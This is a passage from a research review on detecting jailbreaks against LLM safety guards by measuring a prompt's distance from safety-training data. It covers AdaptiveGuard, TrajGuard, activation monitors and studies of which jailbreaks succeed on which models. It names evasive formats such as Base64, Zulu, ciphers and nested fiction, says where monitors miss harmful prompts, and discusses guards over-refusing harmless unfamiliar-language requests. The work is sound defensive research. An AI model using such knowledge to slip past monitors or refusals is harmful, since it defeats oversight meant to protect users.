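4. Train the guard on the flagged prompt, changing only a small set of added weights so that it keeps what it learned before.

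Using the smaller distance measures coverage more directly than MOOD's detectors do, which compare inputs only with safe conversations. Those detectors can treat a harmful request as unfamiliar even if the safety data contain many like it.

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts, or roughly 3.5%. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two training updates on an attack to reach its best performance on new examples of that attack, while LlamaGuard needed four. Base64 and Zulu took longer than most other attacks. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

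The test was easier than real use. Yang and colleagues trained the detector with 17,176 known jailbreaks from another collection, so it had already learned what many attacks look like. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, while some jailbreak templates are much longer, so the detector may have relied partly on length.

Most importantly, the researchers fed back only flagged prompts that really were attacks. In practice, flagged inputs would also include harmless requests in unfamiliar languages and formats, and somebody would have to label them correctly. Treating every flagged input as an attack could train the guard to block requests just because they are in Zulu. The test could not detect this problem because it contained no harmless requests in Zulu, Base64 or the other attack formats.

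### Harmful inputs that look familiar

Detectors can also miss harmful inputs that resemble safe ones. *Trust The Typical* (2026) proposes learning what safe prompts look like and treating anything else as potentially harmful, including requests that are merely off-topic. One of its mathematical results assumes that some harmful prompts lie outside the region that safe prompts occupy. A request for a fake invoice may lie inside that region if it is worded like ordinary office correspondence.

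*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often lay among those for harmless requests. As the model wrote its answer, the jailbreak activations moved toward those for harmful requests. This shift took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2 7B but happened almost immediately in Vicuna 7B.

Their system therefore keeps measuring while the model writes. It subtracts the distance to typical harmful instructions from the distance to typical harmless ones, smooths the result, and raises an alarm if the smoothed value stays high for three tokens in a row. The model then pauses, and a judge reads the prompt and the partial answer. On Vicuna, the average success rate of 12 attacks fell from 75% to 5%. The system increased the false alarm rate on harmless prompts by 1.0 percentage point with the judge, compared with 18.4 points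 without it. The judge ran about once for every 17 ordinary requests, so it added little overhead.

The choice of judge also affects how well attacks are blocked. By default, Liu and colleagues used the model that was writing the answer as the judge. When they replaced it with a guard model trained on examples of ciphers and nested fiction, the success rate of nested-fiction attacks on Vicuna fell from 16% to zero.

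*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* gives another reason to use an independent safeguard. It tested monitors on requests rewritten with new wording, persuasive arguments or jailbreak templates. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor reading activations just before the answer caught 44% of the harmful prompts, and the model's own refusals caught 32%. But the monitor's extra detections closely followed the model's decision to refuse, and some were for prompts the model had refused but the automatic check had not counted as refusals. Such a monitor is therefore likely to fail on many of the same inputs as the model.

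### Familiar from pretraining or from safety training

An input can resemble the data from one stage of training but not another, as in mismatched generalization. If a detector compares inputs with pretraining text, Base64 may look ordinary. A cipher the model has never seen would look unusual, but the model probably can't follow instructions in it.

| Kind of input | Pretraining data | Safety data | Main risk |
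|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English fraud request | Familiar | Familiar | Ordinary mistakes |
| Base64 request the model can decode | Familiar | Unfamiliar | A competent harmful answer |
| Cipher the model cannot read | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Confusion or blanket refusal |

A detector for gaps in safety training needs the safety data as its reference. Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder for Llama that was trained on about a million general chat conversations, so their score for Llama doesn't measure gaps in safety training.

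Recall also depends on which model supplies the activations. In MOOD, distances in the trained guard's activations raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, while distances in the pretrained model's activations, before guard training, raised it only to 39.4%. But Feng and colleagues point out that a trained model can stop representing distinctions that its training data didn't require. An unfamiliar input may then have activations close to those of familiar inputs, and the detector will miss it.

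### Whether distance predicts failed refusals

Developers can use distance to map coverage only if they know that refusal gets less reliable as inputs get further from the safety data. Nobody appears to have shown this. MOOD tests whether distance helps a guard catch bad conversations, and AdaptiveGuard tests whether distance identifies known attacks. The feature count only modestly predicts whether jailbreaks succeed, and it uses a different reference.

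*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety-training prompts with test prompts by training a classifier to tell them apart. For two halves of the training data, the AUROC was 0.503, about the same as guessing. The method is a useful check on whether a test set is new, but it gives one number for the whole set, so it can't show whether refusal fails on the prompts most distant from the training data.

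Some earlier results suggest that distance alone would poorly predict whether a model will give harmful answers or over-refuse. Llama refused almost everything written in look-alike letters but answered many harmful requests written in bold letters, although both are probably rare in safety data.

Failures also depend on the particular model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each model was given the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. The study sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past refusal. The table shows the average correlation of these rates between two models, corrected for sampling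 noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

All 150 models had the same safety data, so a prompt's distance from that data, calculated from text alone or with a separate embedding model, would be the same for every model and could not predict where they differ. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Distances in each model's own activations might capture such differences, but the study didn't test them.

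A common measure could still predict a lot at a correlation of 0.811. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked only about 7% less often against a model from another run on the same data. But some of this agreement probably reflects how blatant a request is and how strong its template is, neither of which is the same as distance from the safety data.

A direct test would use the model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the safety data, then check whether the harm gap shrinks as distance grows. It would need matched harmful and harmless prompts in many languages and formats, excluding any the model can't read. Researchers should also retrain the model with added examples from one distant domain. If distance reflects coverage, that domain should move closer to the safety data, and its harm gap should widen more than in a model given the same number of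 examples from other domains.

Developers can already use detectors to find candidates for testing. They can save a sample of flagged inputs, cluster them, and write matched harmful and harmless prompts for each cluster. If the model answers the harmful requests in a cluster, that cluster needs new training examples, chosen by the methods already described. If the model handles both kinds of request well, developers can add the cluster to the detector's reference data to stop the false alarms. They should also test some unflagged inputs in the same way, because the detector won't flag harmful requests that resemble its reference data.
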